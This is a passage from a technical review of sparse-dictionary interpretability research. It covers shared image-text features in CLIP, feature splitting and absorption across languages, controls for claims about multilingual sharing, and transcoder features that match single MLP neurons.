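If the image activates one feature at strength 1 and the caption activates another, the loss is 2. If both activate the same feature, the loss is √2, or about 1.41. The researchers also randomly mask activations in a coordinated way across the two modalities. They report that more features are active for both modalities and fewer are dead, both with image and text vectors from CLIP and with sound and text vectors from a similar model, CLAP.

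They justify the method with a theorem. Suppose there are $n$ matching image-text pairs and a dictionary of $p$ features, none of which is ever active for both modalities. Then there is another dictionary of $p + n$ features in which the image and text of every pair share at least one active feature, with one more active feature per input. This is weak support for shared concepts, because $n$ is the number of pairs, not concepts. With 600,000 pairs, the theorem allows 600,000 extra features. It proves that the vectors don't force the features to split by modality, but we wouldn't learn much about CLIP from a dictionary with one feature per pair.

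Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in both modalities. A feature could meet that condition while responding to dogs in images and cats in text, so their loss is stricter and rewards similarity between the activations of an image and those of its own caption. They add this loss, with a weight of about 0.0001, to a matching pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

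They used synthetic data with known directions to test whether this loss creates shared features that aren't in the data. When each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities, the new loss raised the SAE's accuracy in recovering the true pattern of activity from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, the accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the loss, so at this weight the loss didn't create such features. It is less clear why the ordinary SAE failed in the first case, since Lee and colleagues' ordinary SAE did well on their own synthetic data when the directions were identical.

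Lee and colleagues calculated how the weight $\lambda$ of each loss affects a single concept. For the method of Dhimoïla and colleagues, the image and text directions merge into the midway direction once

$$\lambda > \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

which is 0.53 for the baseball pair. For the group-sparse loss, if the concept always has strength 1, the pair merges when $\lambda$ is between 0.57 and 1.26. Above 1.26, the cheapest solution is to leave both inputs with no active feature. A merged feature is present in the dictionary in all these cases because the weight was high enough, and the price is the same 21 per cent. The weight of 0.0001 is far below the threshold, although the two aren't on exactly the same scale because Dhimoïla and colleagues normalise the activations first.

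### Matching separate dictionaries afterwards

Lee and colleagues prefer to let the image and text directions differ. They train one SAE on images and one on text, then pair the features one to one to maximize their total correlation. Pairing only renumbers the text features, so it can't affect the reconstruction. To make the comparison fair, the two SAEs together have as many parameters as the single SAE in the other methods.

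The table gives their main results for CLIP, with 32 active features per input. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO images or captions whose correct match ranked first when only the SAE activations were used. Zero-shot classification is the percentage of ImageNet photographs to which CLIP assigned the correct class name out of 1,000.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | Zero-shot classification |
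|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| One SAE, loss of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| One SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Two SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching afterwards more than doubled the best competing retrieval scores. The group-sparse loss raised the reconstruction error by about 17 per cent, as the theory predicts for an SAE that merges directions. But two SAEs had barely lower error than one, because a single SAE trained only to reconstruct had already separated most of its features by modality.

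Results were more mixed in other settings. The group-sparse loss gave better zero-shot classification than matching in six of the seven configurations tested. With 64 active features, it was also slightly better at finding the right caption for an image (11.8 against 11.2). On the largest model, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, matching scored 27.4 on that task and a single ordinary SAE scored 26.5, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The ordinary SAE was far better at classification, scoring 50.9 per cent against 42.4 for matching. A shared dictionary for both modalities therefore does relatively well on a larger model, which might mean that larger models represent a concept's image and text forms in closer directions.

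The test also wasn't quite fair to the competing methods. Lee and colleagues added both losses to a top-k SAE, but Dhimoïla and colleagues designed their loss for matching pursuit. Kaushik and colleagues combine theirs with masking, which the description of the comparison doesn't mention.

Matching by correlation can also pair features that merely occur together, but a steering experiment gives some evidence that the matched features represent the same thing. For each of 80 kinds of object, the researchers found the text feature most associated with captions that mention it. They then added the direction of the matched image feature to the vectors of 100 images without the object, and searched for the most similar images. This found images containing the object more reliably than the other methods did. So the text feature led to an image direction for the same object, even though the two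 directions differ.

### Training sparsity into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of analysing it after training. They widened CLIP's output from 768 numbers to 55,296, applied ReLU so that none could be negative, and trained with the usual contrastive loss, without a decoder or reconstruction term. Each of the 55,296 outputs serves as a feature.

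These two changes make the outputs sparse because products of non-negative numbers can't cancel, as positive and negative products can in ordinary CLIP. An unrelated image and caption can therefore score zero only if they share no active features, and a matching image and caption can score above zero only if they share at least one. If the features split completely by modality, every pair would score zero, and the loss would be no better than guessing.

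The researchers trained on 2.2 billion images with captions and compared two sparse models with an ordinary one of the same size.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Zero-shot classification, average of six tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Caption to image, correct match first | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Image to caption, correct match first | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

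The first sparse model has about 365 active outputs per input. Classification was as good as in ordinary CLIP, but retrieval was worse, and worse still in the sparser version. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models concentrate on a picture's main subject, while COCO captions usually mention several subjects. The wider output also gives the vision encoder 14 per cent more parameters, which may partly explain the classification result. These retrieval scores aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who tested different models after training.

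Qin and colleagues used the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues and found that most features in the sparser model were active for both images and text, even after only 1 per cent of training. They named each feature using the words that activated it most from a list of 98,619, and these words usually agreed with the images. The match is sometimes loose. One feature responds to British currency, buildings and food in pictures, but mainly to city names in text. What a feature represents can also change during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

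The team then connected the sparser vision encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and tested steering across modalities. They passed the name of an ImageNet class through the text encoder and noted which features it activated most. They then set those features to zero in the vectors of photographs of that class and raised the features for another class. Across 50,000 photographs, the assistant's answers moved away from the correct class and towards the new one, although changing many features strongly made the answers break down. Adjusting features identified from text therefore changed what the assistant reported about photographs, which is evidence that text and images use the same features.

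### Does forced sharing find a common feature or create one?

Sparse CLIP creates its shared image and text features, in the sense that its loss can't be low without them. The paper acknowledges that its findings don't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP. It shows that a model with shared features can classify as well as one without that constraint, though it does somewhat worse at retrieval.

Dhimoïla and colleagues' interventions are the strongest evidence that forced sharing finds real shared features in an ordinary CLIP model. In dictionaries trained with their loss on six models, the features active for both modalities carried all of the signal for matching images with text. The features active for only one modality accounted for the modality gap, and removing them closed the gap without harming performance. If the shared features had been artefacts of the loss, matching should have become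 worse when only those features remained.

Lee and colleagues argue that the loss achieves sharing by discarding real differences. They also prove that any modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in images and text, but the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts. If photographs contain things that captions never mention, such as how the picture is cropped, there will be a gap even if every shared concept has one direction. Their measurements of matched features are better evidence than the proof.

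The baseball coordinates show that the two sides may be describing the same vectors. Let $c$ be the midway direction and $d$ the direction at right angles to it, so that

$$\phi = 0.889\,c + 0.458\,d \qquad \psi = 0.889\,c - 0.458\,d$$

A dictionary that contains $\phi$ and $\psi$ can rebuild each vector exactly with one feature. A dictionary that contains $c$, $d$ and $-d$ can also rebuild each vector exactly, but needs two. Ordinary SAE training favors the first dictionary because it is sparser, even though it has no shared feature. In the second, $c$ is shared and adds 0.79 to the match between the photograph and the caption, while the difference between the modalities subtracts 0.21. Removing the one-modality features $d$ and $-d$ makes the image and caption vectors identical, which closes the gap and preserves the match, much as Dhimoïla and colleagues observed. In the first dictionary,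 both features are one-modality, so removing them would remove baseball altogether.

So a common component exists whenever the two directions have a positive cosine similarity, and a loss that rewards joint activation can isolate it without making a photograph and a caption more alike than they are in CLIP. They become more alike only if the loss also discards $d$. The reconstruction error in Lee and colleagues' table suggests that the group-sparse loss discards some of it.

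Comparing the difference direction $d$ across concepts would show how much the two accounts disagree. If $d$ is nearly the same for baseball, policemen and every other concept, the modality gap is close to a single offset, and each concept has essentially one direction once that offset is removed. If $d$ varies from concept to concept, the directions differ as Lee and colleagues describe. They could make this comparison with the matched features they already have.

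All of these results concern models with two separate encoders. Lee and colleagues leave vision-language assistants, such as the one Liao and colleagues studied, to future work, so it is unknown whether separately trained image and text dictionaries would show the same angles in those models.

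## How dictionary size changes whether a feature looks shared

An SAE with enough features represents a concept's photograph direction and caption direction with separate features, while one with too few has to merge some directions, as Lee and colleagues proved for CLIP's joint space. So a concept can look shared in one SAE but not in another trained on the same model. The same can happen with languages, where the result depends on the number of features, how many can be active at once, the training text, and the random seed.

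Two studies of Llama 3.2 1B seem to disagree about whether its last layers are language-specific, and dictionary size may be the reason. Andrylie and colleagues used 131,072 features per layer, while Harrasse and colleagues used about 8,000. But the studies also used different kinds of dictionary and different measures of sharing, and Harrasse and colleagues suspected a training fault, so the disagreement may have little to do with size. Comparisons between dictionaries that differ in only one or two respects give clearer evidence.

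### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. The new features' directions lie close to the original one. Larger dictionaries also have features for concepts that smaller ones miss, such as a group of earthquake features in the 4M and 34M dictionaries that has no nearby counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

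A feature can also split by language. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for bridges, active in English and French. A larger dictionary might replace it with an English bridge feature and a French one, or it might keep the original and add those two. For the bridge concept, the overlap measure that Lindsey and colleagues applied to Haiku gives 1 with the small dictionary, 0 if the larger dictionary replaces the original feature and ⅓ if it keeps it, although the model is the same in all three cases.

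Sonnet's published features seem to have split by subject, not by language. Those near the Golden Gate Bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio. The bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary, yet it ranked first in all six translations. A landmark may appear too rarely in any one language for its feature to split by language, whereas plurals and common words appear often enough in each.

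Andrylie and colleagues list some features that could have come from a split by language, including one for the word "Thailand" in Thai, one for "Brazil" in Portuguese and one for "Pakistan" in Hindi. But these descriptions, like those of the King Sejong features, probably cover only a small part of what the features respond to.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested for splitting by training a probe to recognise a word's first letter from the features of Gemma 2 2B, using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. They limited the probe to the *k* most useful features and counted a split if one more feature raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, two features did much better than one, because one responded to lowercase l and the other to capital L. The same test would work on plurals. If a probe trained on plurals in several languages improved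 sharply with a second feature, the dictionary may have separate plural features for different languages.

### How common a concept must be to get a feature

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the 34M dictionary. The dictionary therefore lacked features for some boroughs even though the model had information about them.

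To find out which concepts have a feature, the team tested 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt naming it and had a model describe the five features most active on the last token. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Frequent concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. In each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a feature passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive features.

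The team did not apply this rule to languages, so what follows is an inference from it. A concept's frequency in one language, as a share of all the text, is its frequency within that language multiplied by the language's share of the text. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens of a language that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data therefore accounts for 1 token in 100 million. With 12 million alive features, the threshold is about 8 in 100 million, so we shouldn't expect a dedicated feature for that concept in that language, however the model represents it. One would become likely only with around 100 million alive features.

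The last column of the table shows what share of the text must be in a language for that language's version of a concept, occurring once per 100,000 tokens, to reach the threshold.

| Dictionary | Alive features | Approximate threshold | Share of text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 3.7% |
| 34M | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 0.8% |

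If the model represents the concept in one direction in every language, all its occurrences count towards one feature. At 1 in 100,000 overall, the concept is 120 times more common than the 34M dictionary requires, so a shared feature is very likely. If each language has its own direction, the dictionary will probably contain a feature for English and perhaps a few other large languages, but not for the small one. The small language's version of the concept then adds to the reconstruction error and is missing from any count of features. A limited dictionary can therefore make a model's rarer languages look more dependent on shared features than they are.

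The team tested this rule only on concepts that a single word expresses unambiguously, and counted them by searching for the word with a space on each side. That search miscounts words with a second meaning, such as "lead", and it would not work for Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. The SAE's training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the team couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be common in the model's training text or in the SAE's. This matters to anyone studying a small language, because they control only the SAE's training text.

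A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Likewise, a multilingual bridge feature and a feature for Icelandic text would identify the Icelandic word for "bridge". A model with fully shared concepts would produce this combination, so the absence of an Icelandic bridge feature is not evidence against sharing.

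Balanced training text reduces the disadvantage of small languages but leaves a bias towards shared features. Harrasse and colleagues trained transcoders with 24,576 features per layer on equal amounts of text in five languages. If Sonnet's rule holds there, a concept with one direction in all five languages needs to occur about once in 24,576 tokens to get a feature, while a concept with its own direction in Arabic needs to occur about once in 4,900 Arabic tokens, or five times as often.

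### Feature absorption

A dictionary can contain a general feature for a concept and still look language-specific because of feature absorption, in which the general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers.

Suppose a model represents the plural in the direction (1, 0) in every language. On Spanish plurals it also adds the direction (0, 1), perhaps to encode agreement between articles and nouns. An English plural then has the activation vector (1, 0) and a Spanish plural has (1, 1). Both dictionaries below rebuild the two vectors exactly.

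| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "plural" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Its encoder weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Direction of the Spanish feature | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Its encoder weights | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Active on an English plural | "Plural" at 1 | "Plural" at 1 |
| Active on a Spanish plural | "Plural" at 1, Spanish at 1 | Spanish at 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty on a Spanish plural | 2λ | 1.41λ |

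Training favours dictionary B because it reconstructs equally well with a lower penalty. In B, the Spanish feature has absorbed the plural, so the "plural" feature is inactive on Spanish. A researcher testing for shared units would conclude that the two languages have separate plural features, although the model uses the direction (1, 0) in both.

The dictionary's weights still contain some signs of the shared direction. The directions of the two features in B have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0 in A. The "plural" feature's encoder weights also no longer match its direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help detect absorption, although it can have other causes.

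They produced the same pattern in an artificial setting with four concepts in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with another, the features followed the pattern in dictionary B.

In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction contained a component for the letter S about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the feature activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that component. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced Gemma's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing it had no significant effect when the S component was first taken out of its direction.

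To measure how common this is, the team looked for words whose first letter a probe could recognise even though every feature for that letter was inactive. They then removed the active features to see whether a single one was supplying the letter. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. Their figures are probably too low, because they count a case only if one feature has by far the largest effect and the general feature is completely inactive. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already moved the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a version that works at every layer and also counts cases where absorption is partial or spread across several features.

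### Has anyone measured absorption across languages?

Apparently no study has directly tested how dictionary size changes whether a feature looks shared. Chanin and colleagues tested only tokens written in the English alphabet, and the concept was a letter, not a meaning. The nearest evidence is in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same first-letter task in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

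Many of the absorbing features they found responded to a word, often along with its translations. One responded to "home", *hogar*, *hjem* and *zuhause*, and another to "love", *Liebe*, *aime* and *amor*. In these cases a feature shared across languages had absorbed a spelling feature. This is the reverse of the Spanish plural example. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1 per cent of the words that the letter feature missed.

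The letter features also missed many non-English words for a different reason. The feature for B was inactive on Indonesian verbs that begin with *ber-*, and the feature for M on verbs with the *meN-* prefix. No other feature had absorbed these verbs. Instead, Gemma itself represented their first letters weakly. When a feature fails in one language, the cause may therefore be either the dictionary or the model, and the list of active features is not enough to determine which.

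Chanin and colleagues' method, if researchers applied it to a grammatical concept, would show whether a feature looks language-specific because of the dictionary or because of the model. They could train a probe for plurals on several languages, collect the Spanish plurals that the probe detects and the plural features miss, and remove the other active features one at a time to find which one carries the plural information. If it were a feature for Spanish plurals, the dictionary would be responsible. If the probe failed on Spanish, the model would probably represent plurals differently in that language.

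Zhang and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation of absorption, that a specific feature takes cases from a general one that contains it. Each of the 7,067 absorbing features they found was active on some tokens that did not activate the general feature. About half of a typical absorbing feature's tokens began with a different letter. In one dictionary, the feature for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and a single feature for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them. That feature was also active on *estanding* and *isStatic*, so "S near the start" and "st anywhere" overlap, but neither contains the other.

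Overlap describes how languages relate to other concepts better than a strict hierarchy does. For example, some plural words are Spanish, but neither group contains the other. Absorption could therefore affect any concept that often occurs in a language that has its own frequently active features.

### Sparsity, training runs and data

The effect of dictionary size depends on how many features can be active at once, as Zhang and colleagues' figures for top-k SAEs show. The last column gives the average number of letters for which one letter's main feature was active on at least half of the tokens, so the ideal value is 1.

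| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Absorption rate | Letters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 40 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| About 65,000 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| About 65,000 | 160 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| About 65,000 | 640 | 0.00 | 8.9 |

With 40 active features, a dictionary 16 times larger had about ten times as much absorption. Raising the number of active features to 160 almost eliminated the absorption, but at 640 the features taken to represent single letters each responded to about nine. If features for a concept in different languages behave the same way, one model could appear to have language-specific features when the dictionary is very sparse, shared features when it is moderately sparse, and features active on nearly everything when it is dense. Zhang and colleagues recommend stating an SAE's sparsity with any claim about its structure.

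In a top-k SAE, researchers can inspect the activations before the SAE discards the smaller ones. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 20 active features, the letter feature had a positive value on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens where only an absorbing feature was active. A random feature was positive on 2 to 12 per cent of them. The letter feature had detected the letter, but other features had larger values. A plural feature that seems inactive on Spanish deserves the same check. (A ReLU SAE has no such ranking step, so its inactive features have no positive value to recover.)

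The random seed matters most for rare features, since Barez et al. and Papadimitriou et al. both report that frequently used features are the most likely to reappear after retraining. Some transcoder features in open models also recur across seeds. Features specific to a small language are rare in most training text, so they are probably among the least likely to reappear.

Failing to find a feature in one training run is poor evidence that it doesn't exist. If each run has an even chance of learning some Turkish feature, a single run will miss it half the time, but five independent runs will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Finding a shared feature in one run is more informative, as long as the feature passes a test against unrelated text, because a dictionary loses a lot of accuracy by merging two unrelated directions.

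### Matryoshka dictionaries

Each nested group in a Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activations without the features that come after it, which makes absorption more expensive. Suppose the first group contains only the "plural" feature from the example above, and the second contains both features. On a Spanish plural, the first group in dictionary A rebuilds (1, 1) as (1, 0), which gives a squared error of 1. In dictionary B the "plural" feature is inactive, so the first group rebuilds nothing and the error is 2. The full dictionaries have no error. The total loss is

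$$\text{A: } 1 + 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 2 + 1.41\lambda$$

Absorption now lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so at any λ above zero. At λ = 2, the penalty would switch off a feature of strength 1 altogether, so 1.7 is far above any useful setting.

The nested groups may also produce the opposite error. If a model represents the plural in different directions in English and Spanish, a small first group may have too few features to represent both, as can happen in any small dictionary. One broad feature would then cover both directions and look shared. Later groups can add features for the difference between the languages, so researchers should report which group a shared feature belongs to. Training a Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary one on the same model and comparing them on translated sentences would show how large each effect is, but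 none of these multilingual studies made that comparison.

### Controls for a claim about sharing

A researcher who wants to show that a model shares concepts between languages should train dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels, with several seeds for each. If the proportion of shared features varies greatly across these dictionaries, it reflects the dictionaries more than the model. Comparing two models of different sizes at one dictionary size doesn't avoid the problem, because the larger model may represent more concepts and so need a larger dictionary.

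The text also needs balancing. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) studied how parliamentary language has changed in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. It matched sentences by length across languages, so that differences in length would not be mistaken for differences between languages, and used at most 400 sentences for each topic, language and decade. The matched sentences were not translations of each other, which was enough for that study, but a claim about shared meaning would need translated text.

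They trained crosscoders, which have one list of features for all the languages but separate encoder and decoder weights for each. A feature's vector can have a different length in each language. They counted a feature as shared if its longest vector was at most four times the length of its shortest, and as specific to a language if its longest was at least four times the length of its second longest. They repeated the count with ratios from two to eight to check that the result didn't depend on the cut-off.

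Some features will look language-specific by chance, so Bhatia and colleagues also trained a null dictionary. They kept the data, dictionary size and training procedure the same but mixed the languages, so that each position in the input could hold a sentence from any of them. The positions therefore have no systematic differences, and any specific features in the null dictionary come from the training method. The team relied on the division into shared and specific features only if the real dictionary had at least twice as many specific features as the null. For instance, they would treat the division as unsupported if the real dictionary had 600 specific features and the null had 400.

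The null dictionary is useful here because there were only about 3,200 distinct sentences per language for dictionaries of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 features. With so little text, features may fit individual sentences. The null dictionary has the same weakness, so comparing against it is more informative than the raw count.

This null tests whether features are really language-specific. Testing whether they are really shared requires a dictionary trained on languages that have no directions in common. One could make such data by centring the Turkish activation vectors and applying the same random rotation to all of them before training. The rotation preserves every distance and angle among the Turkish vectors but removes any alignment with the English vectors. Features that still looked shared would be products of the dictionary, so a claim that the model itself shares features should be based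 on how many more shared features appear without the rotation.

Bhatia and colleagues took two further precautions against mistaking shared features for specific ones. They avoided the usual sparsity penalty, which can shrink a feature more in one language than in another. They also reclassified an apparently specific feature as shared if its direction helped to explain the activations in the other languages. This check would catch some cases of absorption, including the Spanish feature in dictionary B, whose direction is partly the plural direction.

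Interventions on the model should both remove and add a feature, because removal alone can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. In dictionary B, removing the "plural" feature on Spanish text has no effect because the feature is inactive there. The model still uses the feature's direction in Spanish, so adding that direction would push the model towards the plural. Bhatia and colleagues counted an effect only if it was larger than 95 per cent of the effects of random directions of the same length. But they measured effects on probes, and a test of sharing should measure the model's output in each language.

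Qian and Scherrer point out that no such experiment can examine what the dictionary leaves out, so researchers should also report reconstruction quality separately for each language. A dictionary that reconstructs English well and Turkish badly could make Turkish appear to have few features of its own.

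## Gemma 3 and other open models: dictionary features that match single neurons

A dictionary's features depend on its size, sparsity and random seed. A model's neurons don't depend on these choices, and since 2025 several groups have returned to studying neurons to see how much dictionaries add. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) present the most direct challenge to dictionaries in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They found that in the later layers of many open models, about half of the transcoder features active on a typical token closely resemble single neurons.

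### Neurons on the standard tests

Arora and colleagues had already used subject–verb agreement to show that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits. They set every unit outside a circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Circuits built from the activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of its output. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as identifying the city's state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

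In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the SAEBench tests on neurons. They also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token. The table gives some of their results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

| | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts activity | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
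| Recognising a concept from a few units | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

Neurons score nearly as well as the dictionaries, and Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only a limited advantage. But an MLP with random weights also comes fairly close to the dictionaries, and it beats the top ten neurons at recognising concepts, so the three benchmarks don't separate good units from bad ones very well. Absorption is the least informative, since the random MLP scores almost perfectly on it.

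One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind from their ten strongest examples, without knowing which kind each was. The rater could interpret 14 of the neurons, 18 of the units from the top-ten version, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Many of the additional interpretable transcoder features were for surface patterns such as a particular word. Each of the four groups had 8 to 11 units for broader concepts.

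### How to match a feature to a neuron

In Gemma, Qwen and Llama, each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for very negative numbers and barely changes large positive ones. A strong activation therefore usually needs a large positive $g \cdot x$ and a $u \cdot x$ that is large in either direction. The two sets of weights are nearly orthogonal. If they also have the same length, an input of a given size produces the largest positive activation when it points along $g + u$ and the largest negative one when it points along $g - u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. If $o$ is the neuron's output weights, the positive unit adds $o$ to the residual stream and the negative unit subtracts it.

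They then compare each unit with every transcoder feature. A feature with encoder weights $w$ and direction $d$ matches a neuron if

$$\cos(w,\ g \pm u) > 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(d,\ \pm o) > 0.7$$

A match this close is very unlikely to happen by chance in the 2,560-dimensional space of Gemma 3 4B, but the feature need not be an exact copy of the neuron. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, only 49 per cent of the feature direction's squared length lies along the neuron's direction. In most of the transcoders, the matched features form a distinct cluster, with a boundary at a cosine similarity between 0.6 and 0.9.

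Both conditions are necessary. The researchers took pairs with similar output directions and measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The median was about 0.3 or lower when the encoder similarity was below 0.7, and at least 0.95 when it was higher. Matched features are also active less often than their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they were typically active about a third as often, even when the researchers counted only the neurons' strongest activations.

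### How common the matches are

The next table shows what share of the active features matched a neuron, averaged over the first and second halves of each model's layers. The last column counts every feature in the dictionary equally, however rarely it is active.

| Model | Active features matched, first half | Active features matched, second half | Dictionary matched, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
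| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% | 22% |

Matched features are a small part of most dictionaries but account for much of the activity, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of the layers, they made up more than half of the active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, with a looser threshold of 0.6, their share of active features rose from 58 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model.

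In Gemma 3 4B, the share of features that match single neurons is near zero in the earliest layers and clearly higher in later ones, but some other models have many matches in the first half of their layers. The difference between early and late layers is more consistent in attribution graphs, which keep only the features that matter for a particular prediction. In these graphs, matched features made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers and roughly 40 per cent or more in the last third.

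The share also depends on how the transcoder was trained, so the "over half" figure reflects the particular dictionaries as well as the models. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share was between 13 and 25 per cent of activity in the researchers' own top-k transcoders and about 47 per cent in JumpReLU transcoders from a different training program.

### Which features come back after retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of top-k transcoders on that layer, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similar encoder weights and a similar direction.

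| Features in the dictionary | Recurring | Matched to a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At every dictionary size, about nine in ten features that matched a single neuron recurred in another training run. In the largest dictionary, only about 1 per cent of the unmatched features did. Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added very few that recurred.

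One reason is that many unmatched features hardly moved during training. Their encoder weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random initial values, while the matched features kept almost none of their initial direction. When the researchers initialized the encoder weights to the neurons' directions, most stayed there, and the reconstruction error rose only slightly. A top-k transcoder can evidently learn quite different features from the same activations with similar reconstruction error.

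In the JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 matched neurons, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain this group. The group's existence weakens their broader claim that matched features are the only ones with a stable counterpart in the MLP, and suggests that some of the instability comes from top-k training.

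A second kind of evidence comes from comparing how the MLP and the transcoder would respond to a small change in the input. In later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the matched features alone reproduced the MLP's response as well as the full transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3. The unmatched features alone reached about 0.05. However, 0.3 is low, so even the full transcoder does not reproduce the MLP's response accurately.

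A test on arithmetic gave a less clear result. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. In one transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream, 63 of which closely resembled neurons. Removing the 63 lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6 per cent. They regard the 24 as artefacts of training, but these features mattered once the others were gone, perhaps because they carry some of the same information.

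### Where neurons do better and where features do

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared dictionary features with individual neurons in Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neuron activations on each token.

| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Telling units apart by their strongest examples | About equal | About equal |
| Telling units apart by examples from the full range | Worse | Better |
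| Recognising a concept from one unit, mean over 113 tasks | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Change in the model's predictions when the units replace the MLPs | Smaller, after a correction | Larger |
| Reconstruction error | Larger | Smaller |
| Strongest example contains the target word pair | 0.0% | 75.6% |

For the first two tests, a language model saw ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decided which of the two units one more excerpt came from. It was about as accurate for neurons as for features when the excerpts were the strongest examples, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range of activations. This fits the results for the one-layer model.

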